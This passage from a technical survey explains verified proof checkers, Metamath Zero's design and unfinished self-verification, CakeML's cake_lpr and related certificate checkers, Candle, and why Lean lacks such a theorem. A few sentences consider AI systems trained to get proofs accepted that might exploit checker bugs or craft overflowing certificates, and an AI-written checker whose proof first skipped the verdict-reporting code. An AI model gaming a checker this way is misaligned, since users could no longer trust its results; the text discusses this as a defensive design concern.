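The declaration of an ordinary variable lists the names that may appear in whatever replaces it. In the axiom p → ∀x p, the declaration of p does not list x, so whatever replaces p cannot contain x. Otherwise, replacing p with x = 0 would give the false statement "if x = 0, then every number is 0".

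To enforce these restrictions, the checker stores with each expression the set of names that occur in it, and compares these sets when a proof applies a theorem. The test is stricter than necessary because it also counts bound occurrences. If a proof fails for this reason, its author can prove a renamed version of the formula inside the logic and use that instead. The checker never renames a bound variable to avoid a clash, so it lacks the kind of code that caused almost all the implementation bugs in the HOL family.

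### Two files

The human-readable statement file (`.mm0`) contains the axioms, the definitions and the theorems to be proved, but no proofs. The binary proof file (`.mmb`) contains everything else. This is a complete statement file:

```
provable sort wff;
term imp (p q: wff): wff;
infixr imp: $->$ prec 25;

axiom keep (p q: wff): $ p -> q -> p $;
axiom mp (p q: wff): $ p -> q $ > $ p $ > $ q $;

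theorem weaken (p q: wff): $ p $ > $ q -> p $;
```

The first three lines introduce formulas (`wff` stands for "well-formed formula"), implication, and an arrow notation that groups to the right. Dollar signs enclose formulas, and `>` separates hypotheses from the conclusion. The last line states the theorem to be proved, that q → p follows from p.

A proof file may add lemmas and definitions, but not sorts, terms or axioms. Carneiro explains the purpose of this restriction with an imaginary competition to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. The organiser publishes a statement file and accepts proof files from anyone, including gigabytes of machine-learned proof from people acting in bad faith. If the checker accepts one, the theorem follows from the organiser's axioms, and nobody has to inspect the proof for tricks. Many proof systems have convenience features that "no reasonable person would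 use" but that a dishonest entrant could use to produce a contradiction.

The split also makes the trusted text short. A statement of Fermat's Last Theorem needs natural numbers and exponentiation but not the modular forms used in its proof. Carneiro estimates that removing all the theorems from set.mm and keeping the definitions would cut its formal content by 99.27%.

A statement file can leave a definition blank and list the properties the definition must have. For the length of a list, the file might require that the empty list has length 0 and that adding an item increases the length by 1. The proof file must then supply a definition with these properties. The properties are often easier to read than an explicit definition, but the reader has to check that they determine the function, because otherwise the proof's author can choose any function that fits.

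In a conference paper also titled *Metamath Zero*, Carneiro (2020) advises against generating the statement file from the proof's source code, because people rarely look at generated files. He keeps a handwritten statement file under version control, where any change to an axiom is easy to see.

### How the checker processes a proof

The proof file is a list of commands for a simple machine with a stack and a heap. The stack holds expressions and proved statements, written here with the sign ⊢. The heap is a numbered list of items that the proof will need again. The main commands are the following:

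- `Ref i` pushes item i of the heap onto the stack.
- `Term t` pops the arguments of t and pushes the expression built from them.
- `Save` copies the top of the stack to the next free place in the heap.
- `Hyp` pops an expression, records it as a hypothesis, and adds it to the heap as a proved statement.
- `Thm T` applies the theorem or axiom T.

Before `Thm T` runs, the stack must hold proofs of T's hypotheses, followed by the expressions to substitute for T's variables, then the claimed conclusion. The proof of `weaken`, adapted from an example in the thesis, starts with p in place 0 of the heap and q in place 1.

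| Commands | Purpose | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `Ref 0`, `Hyp` | Assume p, and store ⊢ p in place 2 | empty |
| `Ref 0`, `Ref 1` | Choose p and q for the variables of `keep` | p, q |
| `Ref 0`, `Ref 1`, `Ref 0`, `Term imp`, `Save` | Push p, build q → p, and store it in place 3 | p, q, p, q → p |
| `Term imp` | Build the claimed conclusion | p, q, p → (q → p) |
| `Thm keep` | Apply the axiom | ⊢ p → (q → p) |
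| `Ref 2` | Fetch the hypothesis | ⊢ p → (q → p), ⊢ p |
| `Ref 0`, `Ref 3`, `Ref 3` | Choose p and q → p for the variables of `mp`, and push the claimed conclusion | ⊢ p → (q → p), ⊢ p, p, q → p, q → p |
| `Thm mp` | Apply modus ponens | ⊢ q → p |

At the last command, the checker reads a list of matching instructions stored with `mp`. Following them, it first checks that the claimed conclusion is the expression chosen for the second variable of `mp`, here q → p. It then pops ⊢ p and compares p with the expression chosen for the first variable. Finally, it pops ⊢ p → (q → p), confirms that the outermost term is `imp`, and compares the left and right sides with the expressions chosen for the first and second variables. These are the same comparisons the toy checker made for modus ponens, but here they come from the text of the axiom instead of the checker's code.

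The proof ends with a single item on the stack. The checker confirms that this item and the recorded hypothesis match the stored statement of `weaken`, which later proofs may then use.

Definitions need a few more commands. Suppose that p ∧ q abbreviates ¬(p → ¬q) and the stack contains a proof of the long form. The command `Conv` turns it into a proof of p ∧ q but leaves an obligation on the stack to show that the two formulas are equal by definition. `Unfold` expands the abbreviation, and `Refl` removes the obligation once both sides are the same object. A proof fails if an obligation remains at the end.

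### Why the checker can be small and fast

Carneiro's first principle is that the checker never searches. The proof specifies every theorem, every substitution and every definition to unfold. Proof assistants often have to solve for unknown parts of two expressions at once (unification). The Metamath Zero checker only has to match a fixed pattern against an expression, with the value of every variable already given. The kernels of Lean and Rocq, by contrast, must determine themselves whether two expressions are equal by definition, which can involve long computations and choices about what to unfold first.

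The second principle is never to repeat anything. If A₀ is a formula, A₁ is A₀ → A₀, A₂ is A₁ → A₁, and so on, then A₃₀ written out in full contains over a billion copies of A₀. The proof file builds this formula with 30 uses of `Term`, because each formula refers twice to the one before it.

Sharing also lets the checker compare two formulas just by comparing their memory addresses. In the example, the proof builds q → p once and then fetches it from place 3, so both occurrences have the same address. If a proof builds the same formula twice and then needs the copies to match, the checker rejects the proof even though the reasoning is correct. The program that writes the proof file has to prevent this, and a mistake there can only make the checker reject a valid proof.

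Every command except `Thm` therefore takes a small, fixed amount of work. `Thm` has to read the statement of the theorem it applies, so checking a proof of length n whose longest theorem statement has length m takes time proportional to mn in the worst case. In practice, checking takes close to linear time, because slow cases need a statement about as long as the whole file and a proof that uses it repeatedly. A hostile author could construct such a file to slow the checker, but it wouldn't make the checker accept anything false.

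The checker reads the file in place in memory, in one pass, without converting most of the data. A separate index holds the names of theorems and variables, and the checker uses it only to report errors.

In September 2019, Carneiro's C version of the checker had 730 lines and compiled to about 1,500 lines of assembly. It processed roughly 100 megabytes per second and checked set.mm, the Metamath library of about 30,000 proofs, in 500 milliseconds. The 2020 paper reports 195 milliseconds for set.mm on one core of a 3.9 GHz Intel processor, with less than a megabyte of working memory. In the thesis, the fastest ordinary Metamath checker takes 927 milliseconds, also on a 3.9 GHz Intel processor, and the standard one takes about 8 seconds.

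Carneiro concedes that the comparison is unfair, because the translation into Metamath Zero rearranges the library and adds information to make checking easier. The translation also leaves Metamath's definitions as axioms, so the 195 milliseconds do not include checking that those definitions are harmless.

Programs outside the trusted base do the work that the checker avoids. People write proofs in a richer language called Metamath One, which has tactics and fills in missing details. Its main implementation has about 26,000 lines of Rust, not counting a compiler with another 29,000 lines. In 2020, a library of about 1,000 theorems on arithmetic took 5.5 seconds to compile and 2 milliseconds to check.

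### Lemmas in place of new checkers

Metamath Zero's checker takes only tiny steps, so Carneiro relies on lemmas to keep proofs from becoming enormous. Each lemma can work like an instruction in a small programming language. This approach keeps the checker fixed, whereas Milawa solved the same problem by replacing its checker with more powerful ones.

Adding 1 in hexadecimal shows how. Hexadecimal digits run from 0 to f, which stands for 15. The library has a lemma for each digit below f, such as 3 + 1 = 4. Another lemma handles the carry: if a + 1 = b, then adding 1 to the number written as a followed by f gives b followed by 0. To prove that 3ff + 1 = 400 (1,023 + 1 = 1,024 in decimal), a tactic applies the carry lemma twice, reducing the goal first to 3f + 1 = 40 and then to 3 + 1 = 4, which is the lemma for 3. The proof takes three lemma applications, one per digit, whereas just writing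 1,023 in Peano arithmetic's notation would take 1,023 successor symbols applied to 0.

Carneiro argues that in an expressive logic any computation can be turned into a proof whose length is proportional to the computation's running time. This is a strong reason to prefer a fixed, simple checker. But the constant factor matters for long computations, because each step has to be written to the proof file and read back. A Milawa-style checker can run a verified procedure directly, without recording its steps.

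### Specifying the machine

The plan for self-verification is to prove, in Peano arithmetic, a theorem about the exact bytes of a checker's executable file. Peano arithmetic is a standard theory of the natural numbers and one of the weakest that could suffice for this proof. The theorem requires a mathematical description of the processor. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (Carneiro, 2019) presents one.

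The target is an ordinary Intel-compatible processor (x86-64) running Linux, so that anyone can repeat the check. The machine's state consists of its registers, a few flags, the contents of memory with read, write and execute permissions, and the address of the next instruction. One relation connects bytes with the instructions they encode, and another connects the states before and after an instruction runs. Together they define a single step, which fetches executable bytes at the current address, decodes them, advances the address, and carries out the instruction.

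Carneiro describes input and output by adding two lists to the state, one for the bytes the program has read from standard input and one for the bytes it has written. He also describes ELF, the Linux format for executable files, in just enough detail to define how a simple program starts.

| Part of the specification (2019) | Lines |
|---|---|
| Peano arithmetic, lists, sets and bit operations | 311 |
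| x86-64 instructions | 1,095 |
| ELF format, input and output | 237 |

The processor takes up most of the text, as it does in Appel and colleagues' trusted base. Carneiro also wrote the instruction part in Lean, in 766 lines. Both versions are based on a model of about 1,600 lines in a specification language called Sail, and Carneiro found a few minor bugs in that model. Carneiro rejected an alternative model, which was spread over several thousand files, partly because a person has to be able to read the specification.

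By the time of the thesis, the model covered about 89 of roughly 1,500 x86 instructions. The omissions are safe because nobody can prove a program correct if it might run an instruction the model does not cover. The model has no next state for such an instruction, and a proof of correctness must show that the program never gets stuck. A mistake in one of the 89 would be more serious, since the proof could then rely on behavior that real processors do not have.

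Carneiro did prove some facts that test the model, including that a sequence of bytes never decodes to two different instructions. Comparing each of the roughly 46 instruction formats with every other would give 2,116 cases. The proof instead splits the formats by one bit of the opcode at a time, until each group has only one member.

### A theorem about the checker's own bytes

*Metamath and Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2023) defines a program as correct if it meets two conditions. No execution from a permitted starting state leads to undefined behaviour, and if the program exits successfully after reading input I and writing output O, then I and O satisfy the specification. For the checker, the specification is that the statement file it read is provable, meaning that every theorem in the file follows from its axioms.

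The model has no file system. In the model, reading the proof file can return any bytes. The theorem would therefore cover every possible proof file, including one written to exploit a buffer overflow.

This theorem is about provability, not truth, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not rule out proving it in Peano arithmetic. People would still have to read and trust the formal definition of "provable", which covers every stage from the characters of the statement file to the inference rules.

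Writing such a proof by hand for thousands of bytes would be tedious, so Carneiro designed a programming language, Metamath C, with a compiler that outputs a proof along with each program. The checker examines a new proof for each program because the Metamath C compiler, unlike the CompCert compiler, has no single theorem covering all the programs it translates. After producing the machine code, the compiler proves which instructions the bytes encode. It must then prove that these instructions do what the source program specifies. If the compiler has a bug, the proof should fail, so the compiler is not part of the trusted base.

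### Can a checker vouch for itself?

Carneiro warns in the 2019 paper that a bug in a prover may let someone prove that the prover has no bugs. The damaged toy checker is an extreme case because it accepts every formula, including any statement of its own correctness. In the thesis, Carneiro compares such a proof to a suspect's assurance that they are telling the truth.

The proposed answer is to make the trusted part small enough for a person to inspect. That part includes the checker's binary and the statement of the correctness theorem, but not the proof or the compiler. A person reads the code, and the checker then checks a proof about the same code. Carneiro's 2022 thesis defence slides, *Metamath Zero*, present this circular proof as a way to strengthen an ordinary argument for correctness, which is needed anyway.

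Human reading and formal proof work better together than either does alone because people and programs make different mistakes. Careful readers of Milawa's 1,700-line kernel missed two errors that a formal proof exposed. Someone who tries in good faith to prove a faulty checker correct will probably get stuck at the fault, as with the missing comparison in the toy example. This protection is weaker if the proof comes from an AI system trained to get proofs accepted. In that case it helps to have a second checker for the same language. Metamath Zero has checkers in C, Rust and Haskell, and a proof that exploits a coding error in one would probably fail in the others. All three could still be based on the same misunderstanding of the logic.

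Even a completed proof would leave the physical machine and its privileged software unverified. Debuggers, programs with administrator rights, firmware and hardware can change the checker's memory while it runs, and the checker cannot detect the change. Much of the firmware and hardware is also closed to inspection.

### How far the self-verification got

By September 2019, Carneiro had finished the definitions of Metamath Zero, the x86 instructions and the ELF format, and a formal statement that a correct checker exists. He still had to write the proofs about x86 and the verified checker itself.

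By 2022, Carneiro had constructed all the functions and relations that the x86 specification requires and had proved the result about decoding. The Metamath C compiler mostly worked for producing executable programs. It could also generate a proof of which instructions a program's bytes encode, but not yet the full proof that those instructions meet the program's specification. The thesis describes the final theorem as "not yet complete", and the file meant for it contained mainly experiments. In February 2023, Carneiro's slides still listed the Metamath C version of the checker as under construction.

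The 730-line C program is a checker designed to be verified, but the proof is not finished. The project's page, *Metamath Zero* (digama0), describes it as "intended for formalization". A user has to trust the C code and the C compiler, or read roughly 1,500 lines of assembly. Milawa has a much larger verified runtime and a far more restrictive logic, but its theorem about machine code has been fully proved.

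### The price of translation

Most formal mathematics is in other systems, and few people will move to Metamath Zero, so Carneiro hopes to use it as a common format, with programs that translate proofs from other languages. He argues in his thesis that the kernels of Coq, Lean and Isabelle are so complex that a verified checker for any of them is "nearly impossible". If translation worked well enough, one verified Metamath Zero checker could check proofs from all of them.

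The checker examines the translator's proofs, so nobody has to trust them, but a person has to confirm that the translated statement means the same as the original. For example, Carneiro transferred Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers from Metamath to Lean by way of Metamath Zero. Metamath and Lean construct the natural numbers differently, so Carneiro had to prove that the two constructions correspond before restating the theorem in normal Lean style.

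Even translating from Metamath, a close relative, can make proofs longer. Metamath allows two differently named bound variables to be the same variable, whereas Metamath Zero treats them as distinct. One Metamath theorem may therefore become several, one for each way its variables could coincide, and with ten such variables there are 115,975 ways. Real theorems almost never need more than one version, so the library stays manageable.

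Proofs in richer logics are harder to translate into Metamath Zero. Ecosyste.ms lists a *HOL Zero to Metamath Zero translator* that Carneiro created in July 2021 and last changed that August. HOL Zero is a small prover in the HOL family, and its logic is much simpler than Lean's. A Lean proof can leave long computations to the kernel, so a few lines of Lean may stand for millions of steps. A translation would have to include every step, along with the reasoning about types that Lean's kernel does automatically. Its size would depend on how much work the kernel does, which may not be clear from the length of the Lean proof.

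Carneiro's thesis gives no measured size for a translated Lean library. At 100 megabytes per second, the checker could read even a terabyte in just under three hours. But another program would first have to generate that terabyte, and anyone repeating the check would need a copy.

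## The CakeML checkers: solver certificates checked by proved machine code

Carneiro's Metamath C compiler has to produce a new proof for every program it compiles, and the part that does this is unfinished. The developers of CakeML, a programming language in the ML family, instead proved once, in HOL4, that their compiler preserves the behaviour of every program it translates. Anyone who proves a CakeML program correct can therefore extend the proof to the program's machine code with little further work. Several programs built this way check the answers of automatic solvers.

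### Why "no solution" needs a certificate

A SAT solver takes a formula of propositional logic and looks for an assignment of true or false to each variable that makes the formula true. Engineers often translate a question about a chip or a program into a formula whose solutions would be bugs, so an answer of "unsatisfiable" lets them conclude that the design is free of that bug. If the solver finds a solution, it prints the values, and anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula. An answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with no values to check, and trying every assignment is infeasible because even 100 variables have more than 10³⁰ possible assignments.

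Solvers sometimes return "unsatisfiable" for problems that have solutions. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports this error in z3, a widely used solver for a richer logic, and in three other solvers.

A solver can supply a certificate almost as a by-product of its work, as Tan (2024) explains in *Covering the Last Mile in Trustworthy Automated Reasoning with CakeML*. A modern SAT solver guesses a value for a variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it records a new constraint that rules out the combination of values that caused it. If the solver eventually derives a constraint that nothing can satisfy, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the solver only has to print the recorded constraints to give a proof.

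This list can be long. Real certificates can take up many terabytes, and most complexity theorists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate in any format.

### LRAT on four clauses

SAT solvers work with clauses. A clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula requires every clause to be true. Here are four clauses over two variables:

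```
1.  x or y
2.  not x or y
3.  x or not y
4.  not x or not y
```

Each of the four possible assignments makes one clause false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Solvers read formulas in a format called DIMACS, which uses numbers for variables, a minus sign for "not" and a 0 at the end of each clause. With 1 for x and 2 for y, the file is as follows:

```
p cnf 2 4
1 2 0
-1 2 0
1 -2 0
-1 -2 0
```

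Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, introduced the certificate format LRAT. For this formula, two lines are enough:

```
5 2 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

A line consists of a number for the new clause, its literals, a 0, a list of hints, and a final 0. The hints are the numbers of earlier clauses, in the order the checker should use them.

The first line adds clause 5, which is just "y", with hints 1 and 2. The checker assumes that y is false. Clause 1 can then be true only if x is true, so the checker records x as true. Both literals of clause 2 are now false, which is a contradiction. Therefore y is true in every solution, and the checker adds clause 5 to its list.

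The second line adds the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true. This time the checker has nothing to assume. Clause 5 makes y true, clause 3 then makes x true, and every literal in clause 4 is now false. The four original clauses therefore have no solution.

At each hint, the checker deletes the literals that are already false. If one literal remains, it must be true, and if none remains, the step is complete. The checker never chooses a clause or backtracks. A wrong hint can only make it reject. For example, if the hints for clause 5 were 3 and 1, clause 3 would already be true once y is false, clause 1 would give x, and the list would end without a contradiction.

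Many solvers output their clauses in an older format, DRAT, which has no hints. A DRAT checker has to find the useful clauses itself, and Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that confirming a single new clause can take thousands of deductions. Doing this quickly requires elaborate data structures, which are hard to verify. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues therefore leave the search to an unverified program, drat-trim, which reads the DRAT file and writes an LRAT file for the verified checker. Philipp's project found a soundness defect in drat-trim. Such a defect could lead a user who relies on drat-trim alone to accept a wrong answer, but a verified LRAT checker would reject the resulting file.

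Some solvers now write LRAT directly, so a checker can read the certificate while the solver is still running. Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* describes one such checker, lrat_isa. The certificate also marks which clauses the checker can delete, and when. For example, the line `6 d 1 2 0` deletes clauses 1 and 2. Szeider's *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) reports a 491 GB certificate in which at most 0.20% of the added clauses were in use at any one time.

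### Steps that remove solutions

Every clause in the example follows from earlier ones. LRAT also allows a solver to add a clause that does not follow, as long as a formula that had a solution still has one. For example, if the whole formula is "x or y", the clause "x" does not follow, because x could be false and y true. Adding it still leaves the formula with a solution, because no clause contains "not x".

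The general rule, called RAT, uses one literal l of the new clause C. For every existing clause D that contains "not l", the certificate must show that "C, or the rest of D" follows from the formula. If a solution of the formula makes C false, changing l to true makes C true. This change can only falsify a clause D that contains "not l". For each such D, "C, or the rest of D" was true before the change and C was false, so the rest of D was true, and it remains true. The altered assignment therefore satisfies both the old formula and C.

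Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023), in *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, went further and allowed a step to change several variables at once. Their format, LPR, includes LRAT, and their checker, cake_lpr, handles both. One of their examples is the claim that four pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only three. The LPR proof has 12 lines, and an automatic conversion to RAT steps has 264.

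These stronger steps are rare in practice. According to Lammich, the plain steps used in the four-clause example have been enough for all the top solvers in recent SAT competitions, with one exception in 2023.

### How cake_lpr is built

Tan and colleagues first defined formulas, solutions and valid LPR proofs in HOL4's higher-order logic, treating clauses as sets of literals. They then proved that a formula with a valid proof has no solution. Each proof step preserves the existence of a solution, and deleting a clause only removes a constraint. If the original formula had a solution, the final one would too, which is impossible because it contains the empty clause.

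Next, they wrote the checking algorithm as a function in the same logic, representing literals as integers and clauses as lists. They proved that if this function returns "yes", a valid proof exists.

The function would be too slow for large files, so the third stage produces an efficient program. CakeML has a tool that translates HOL4 functions into source code, proves that the code computes the same results, and gives the conditions under which it runs without errors. *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (2017) describes an earlier CakeML checker, for bounds on rounding errors, whose developers had to prove such conditions, including the absence of division by zero. Tan and colleagues wrote the busiest parts of cake_lpr by hand and proved them correct. This code stores the current assignment in an array of bytes, so looking up a literal takes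 constant time, and it reads the certificate one line at a time.

The last stage is compilation, which takes place inside HOL4. The CakeML compiler is a function in HOL4's logic, and a theorem states that the compiled program behaves like its source code. HOL4 evaluates this function on the source code of cake_lpr and proves that the result is a specific string of bytes. Together, these two theorems turn the proof about the source code into a proof about the bytes. The developers call this method binary code extraction.

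They produced an executable version of the compiler in the same way, by having HOL4 evaluate the compiler on its own source code. Unlike CompCert, CakeML therefore does not depend on an unverified compiler. This approach requires a very large development. According to Tan, it had almost 700,000 lines in June 2024, and compiling the compiler inside HOL4 took about 24 hours on a server with 64 GB of memory. Every new checker can reuse this work.

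### The theorem about the machine code

Tan, Heule and Myreen, in *Verified LRAT and LPR Proof Checking with cake_lpr*, summarise the final theorem. Suppose that a processor of the common x64 type has the code of cake_lpr in memory, and that the command line and the files fit CakeML's model of them. Then the following hold:

- The program stops without crashing, although it may stop early because it has run out of memory.
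- Its only effect on the file system, in the model, is to print text on the standard output and error streams.
- If the user gave it a formula file and a certificate file, and it prints `s VERIFIED UNSAT` on standard output, then the formula file exists, the parser reads it as a formula, and that formula has no solution.

The conclusion refers to the formula file but not the certificate. It therefore holds for every certificate, including one that an AI system has constructed to overflow a buffer or make the parser misread it. A bad certificate can at most use up time and memory. Szeider found that cake_lpr ran out of memory on a 58.7 GB certificate with a 4.3 GB heap, and the successful run used 12.9 GB.

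The theorem also covers the line that the user reads. Philipp's project shows how a proof can leave this out. AI agents wrote an LRAT checker in Rust and verified it with the tool Verus, but at first the proof did not cover the code that reports the verdict. During a test with deliberately planted errors, a version with its exit calls swapped still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. The agents then extended the proof to cover the reporting code.

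A user can divide the checking of a very large proof among many machines, and Tan and colleagues proved a second theorem for this case. Each run of cake_lpr prints the range of steps it has checked, with hashes (short fingerprints) of the files it used. A final run confirms that the hashes match and that the ranges leave no gap. The user still has to make sure that the combined output came from runs of cake_lpr.

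### What users still have to trust

The proof removes the need to trust the compiler, the memory manager and the code that reads files, all of which were among the layers of trust listed at the start. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists what must still be trusted.

- **The definitions in the theorem.** These are the definition of the parser, which determines what formula a file contains, and the definition of "unsatisfiable". Tan and colleagues proved that printing any well-formed formula and parsing the result gives back the same formula, so the parser cannot lose a clause from a file in the printer's style. A cautious user can also run cake_lpr on the formula file alone, and it will print the formula as it has understood it.
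- **The model of the machine.** It describes the processor's instructions, the layout of memory and the calls to the operating system.
- **HOL4**, and the computer system that it runs on, as for Milawa.

The theorem concerns the formula in the file, so the user must also trust whatever program translated the original question into that formula. If the translation adds a wrong constraint, that constraint may exclude the bug the engineer was looking for, and cake_lpr will correctly confirm that the altered formula has no solution. Szeider's remedy is to write the translation in a proof assistant and prove there that an unsatisfiable formula implies the original claim.

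A similar gap appears when someone uses the checker's result in another system. Szeider describes how Subercaseaux and colleagues formalized in Lean the theorem that any 30 points in the plane with no three on a line include the corners of an empty convex hexagon. They sent the solvers' certificates to cake_lpr and recorded its verdicts in Lean as an axiom. No proof connects the line cake_lpr prints with the axiom Lean receives, so a user has to trust the code in between.

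### Speed

In 2026, Szeider compared several checkers on the same certificates. The table gives the processor time for two of those certificates, both about Ramsey numbers, which concern unavoidable patterns in graphs.

| Checker | What the proof covers | 276 MB certificate (seconds) | 58.7 GB certificate (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrat-check | No proof | 2.77 | 631 |
| cake_lpr | Machine code | 8.26 | 2,560 |
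| lrat_isa | Code for the LLVM compiler | 0.72 | not run |
| Szeider's tool in Lean | Lean source code | 13.1 | 3,110 |

On these files, cake_lpr takes three to four times as long as lrat-check, an unverified C program. This agrees with earlier measurements by Tan and colleagues, in which cake_lpr took at most five times as long on certificates full of RAT steps. The largest had about 9.5 million steps, and cake_lpr checked it in 44.2 seconds, compared with 9.3 seconds for lrat-check. Two older verified checkers, written in ACL2 and Coq, did not finish within 10,000 seconds. For certificates with the stronger LPR steps, cake_lpr was about ten times slower than a C checker.

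Verification itself does not cause the slowdown, because lrat_isa also has a soundness proof and is faster than the unverified program, partly because it reads a more compact binary form of the certificate. The proof of lrat_isa stops at the input to LLVM, an optimising compiler that the user has to trust. CakeML's verified compiler optimises much less. The AI-written checker in Philipp's project was also faster than cake_lpr, by about eight times on 29 certificates of up to 150 MB, but its users must trust the Rust compiler and the part of Verus that translates Rust into logic. Philipp took these timings on a laptop that was also doing other work and treats them as rough.

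For most users, comparing checking time with solving time is more relevant. The solver took 294 minutes to produce the 58.7 GB certificate, and cake_lpr took 43 minutes to check it. Checking also parallelizes well. Tan and colleagues split one mathematical problem into 5,226 parts, and checking them all took 3,872 seconds on one thread and 60 seconds on 128.

Some solvers run on many machines at once and exchange clauses, so no single machine has the whole proof. *FMCAD'26* (2026), an announcement from the SAT research group SAtRes, presents ImpCake, a system by Tan, Schreiber, Åman Pohjola and Myreen that checks the clauses while such solvers are running. The group describes it as the first formally verified system to do so, and reports that it adds less than 20% to the running time compared with unverified checking of the same kind.

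### Use in competitions

The annual SAT Competition is a demanding public test for proof checkers, because entrants optimise their solvers for speed and a single wrong answer can spoil a ranking. The organisers used cake_lpr to validate proofs in 2020. According to the competition's slides, 26 sequential solvers ran on 400 problems in the 2025 main track, and entrants could choose among several verified checkers, including cake_lpr. SAT Competition's *Output Format* requires every solver in the main track to write a proof whenever it answers "unsatisfiable", and lists cake_lpr and the related CakePB among the checkers for 2026.

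If no certificate format can express a solver's methods, the solver must enter an experimental track, where it has to beat at least one of the main track's top three solvers to win an award. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* also lists separate categories for solvers that AI systems have generated or tuned. These solvers follow the same rules as the rest, so one can compete even if no person has read its code.

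### Checkers for other kinds of constraint

Clauses are a poor language for some problems, so the CakeML group has built checkers for other kinds of certificate.

CakePB, or cake_pb, handles pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities between sums of variables that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a problem contains x + y ≤ 1, y + z ≤ 1 and x + z ≤ 1. Adding all three gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≤ 3, and dividing by 2 gives x + y + z ≤ 1.5. The left side is a whole number, so it is at most 1. If another constraint requires at least two of the variables to be 1, the problem has no solution. A certificate lists which inequalities to add and what to divide by, and the checker does the arithmetic. The same method can certify that an answer is the best possible. In a minimization problem, for example, the certificate can give a solution with value 17 and then refute the claim that a solution with a lower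 value exists.

VeriPB is the certificate format for this kind of reasoning, and several types of solver can produce it, including SAT and constraint solvers. An unverified program, also called VeriPB, expands a solver's proof into simpler steps for CakePB, much as drat-trim does for cake_lpr. PB26, the 2026 competition for pseudo-Boolean solvers, uses both programs. Its organisers mention that the latest VeriPB is a complete rewrite, which may have introduced bugs, but a bug in VeriPB could not make CakePB accept a false result.

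CakePB also has versions that accept a graph instead of a list of inequalities. They can handle, for example, the problem of finding the size of the largest clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to each other. A verified program translates the graph into inequalities, and another translates the conclusion back into a statement about the graph. The final theorem is about cliques, and the user no longer has to trust the translation.

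The checker cake_xlrup is for formulas that combine clauses with XOR constraints, which require an odd number of the listed variables to be true. For example, the three XOR constraints on x and y, on y and z, and on x and z can't all hold. If they did, each constraint would have an odd number of true variables, so the three counts would add up to an odd total. But each variable appears in two constraints, so the total must be even. Expressing an XOR constraint on n variables takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses, so reasoning about the constraint directly saves a great deal of space.

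The fourth checker, cake_vipr, checks proofs for mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers and others can be fractions. If x must be a whole number, 2x ≥ 1 implies x ≥ 1, but otherwise it implies only x ≥ ½. The checker therefore must track each variable's type. Certificates about neural networks also use linear arithmetic.

These checkers share the compiler, the memory manager, the arithmetic for large numbers, the code for reading files and the tools for translating functions into programs. Their final theorems also have the same form. For each new format, the developers must define the problem and its input file, prove the new rules sound, and make the common steps fast. Tan explains that some of these speed improvements carry over to other formats. For example, stopping with an exception when a check fails helps in every checker, because successful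 steps then need no extra wrapping. Other improvements are specific to one format, such as storing intermediate results for expensive pseudo-Boolean steps.

### Candle

In 2011, after a talk about the verified runtime for Milawa, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk asked whether the same could be done for HOL Light. The eventual answer was Candle, a copy of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, Candle accepts the same variant of OCaml syntax as HOL Light so that working in the two feels as similar as possible.

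Verifying HOL Light is harder than verifying cake_lpr, which reads its certificates as data. In HOL Light, an LCF system, proofs are programs that run alongside the kernel. A verified version therefore has to include a compiler for whatever the user types, and the correctness proof has to cover every program a user might enter.

*Candle* (2025), by Abrahamsson, Kumar, Myreen and Sewell, presents the theorem that every fact the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. The theorem covers only exported facts because a user's program can print any text, including text that looks like a theorem. This removes one of the main drawbacks of LCF systems for people who receive AI-written proofs. Running an untrusted proof script in Candle may waste time, but it cannot produce a false exported theorem unless one of the assumptions behind Candle's correctness proof fails.

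Those assumptions resemble the ones for cake_lpr. Candle's logic is essentially the same as HOL4's, so the proof must also assume something stronger than that logic, as Harrison's proof did.

Candle's code comes from the same lightly optimising compiler as cake_lpr's. Provers of this type are particularly slow at calculation, because the kernel normally creates a new theorem for each small step. Abrahamsson and Myreen (2023) added a function to Candle's kernel that evaluates expressions directly, which made certain proofs by calculation several orders of magnitude faster. They extended the soundness proof to cover the new function, so, as with Milawa's extensions, users do not have to take its code on trust.

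### Why Lean has no such theorem

CakeML has made it routine to compile a checker into machine code that provably behaves like its source. Someone could write a checker for Lean proofs in CakeML and compile it this way, but this would be of limited value without a proof that the source code is correct, which is the difficult part for Lean.

One difficulty is defining what statements in the logic mean. For cake_lpr, this takes a few lines: a formula is unsatisfiable if every assignment makes it false. Higher-order logic needs a universe of sets, but a fairly modest one. Lean's logic has types that depend on values, an infinite hierarchy of universes, and user-defined inductive types that add new rules. It can prove more than standard set theory can, so a proof that all its theorems are true needs assumptions stronger than set theory's and far stronger than HOL4's.

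The other difficulty is the kernel's algorithm. LRAT hints specify each step for cake_lpr, and Candle's kernel applies whichever rule the user's program requests, but Lean's kernel takes many shortcuts when it tests whether two expressions are equal by definition. A soundness proof must show that every shortcut agrees with the rules of the logic. A theorem claiming only that accepted statements have derivations would avoid the strong assumptions about sets, but its proof would still have to cover every shortcut.

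Lean can still use verified checkers for simpler logics. Its standard library includes an LRAT checker with a soundness proof in Lean, and Szeider's tool uses it to turn certificates into Lean theorems. For practical speed, Lean runs the checker as compiled code and records the result as an axiom. As Szeider points out, nobody has verified Lean's compiler or runtime, so such a theorem depends on both as well as the kernel.

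## Lean4Lean: verifying a checker for the logic that AI provers use

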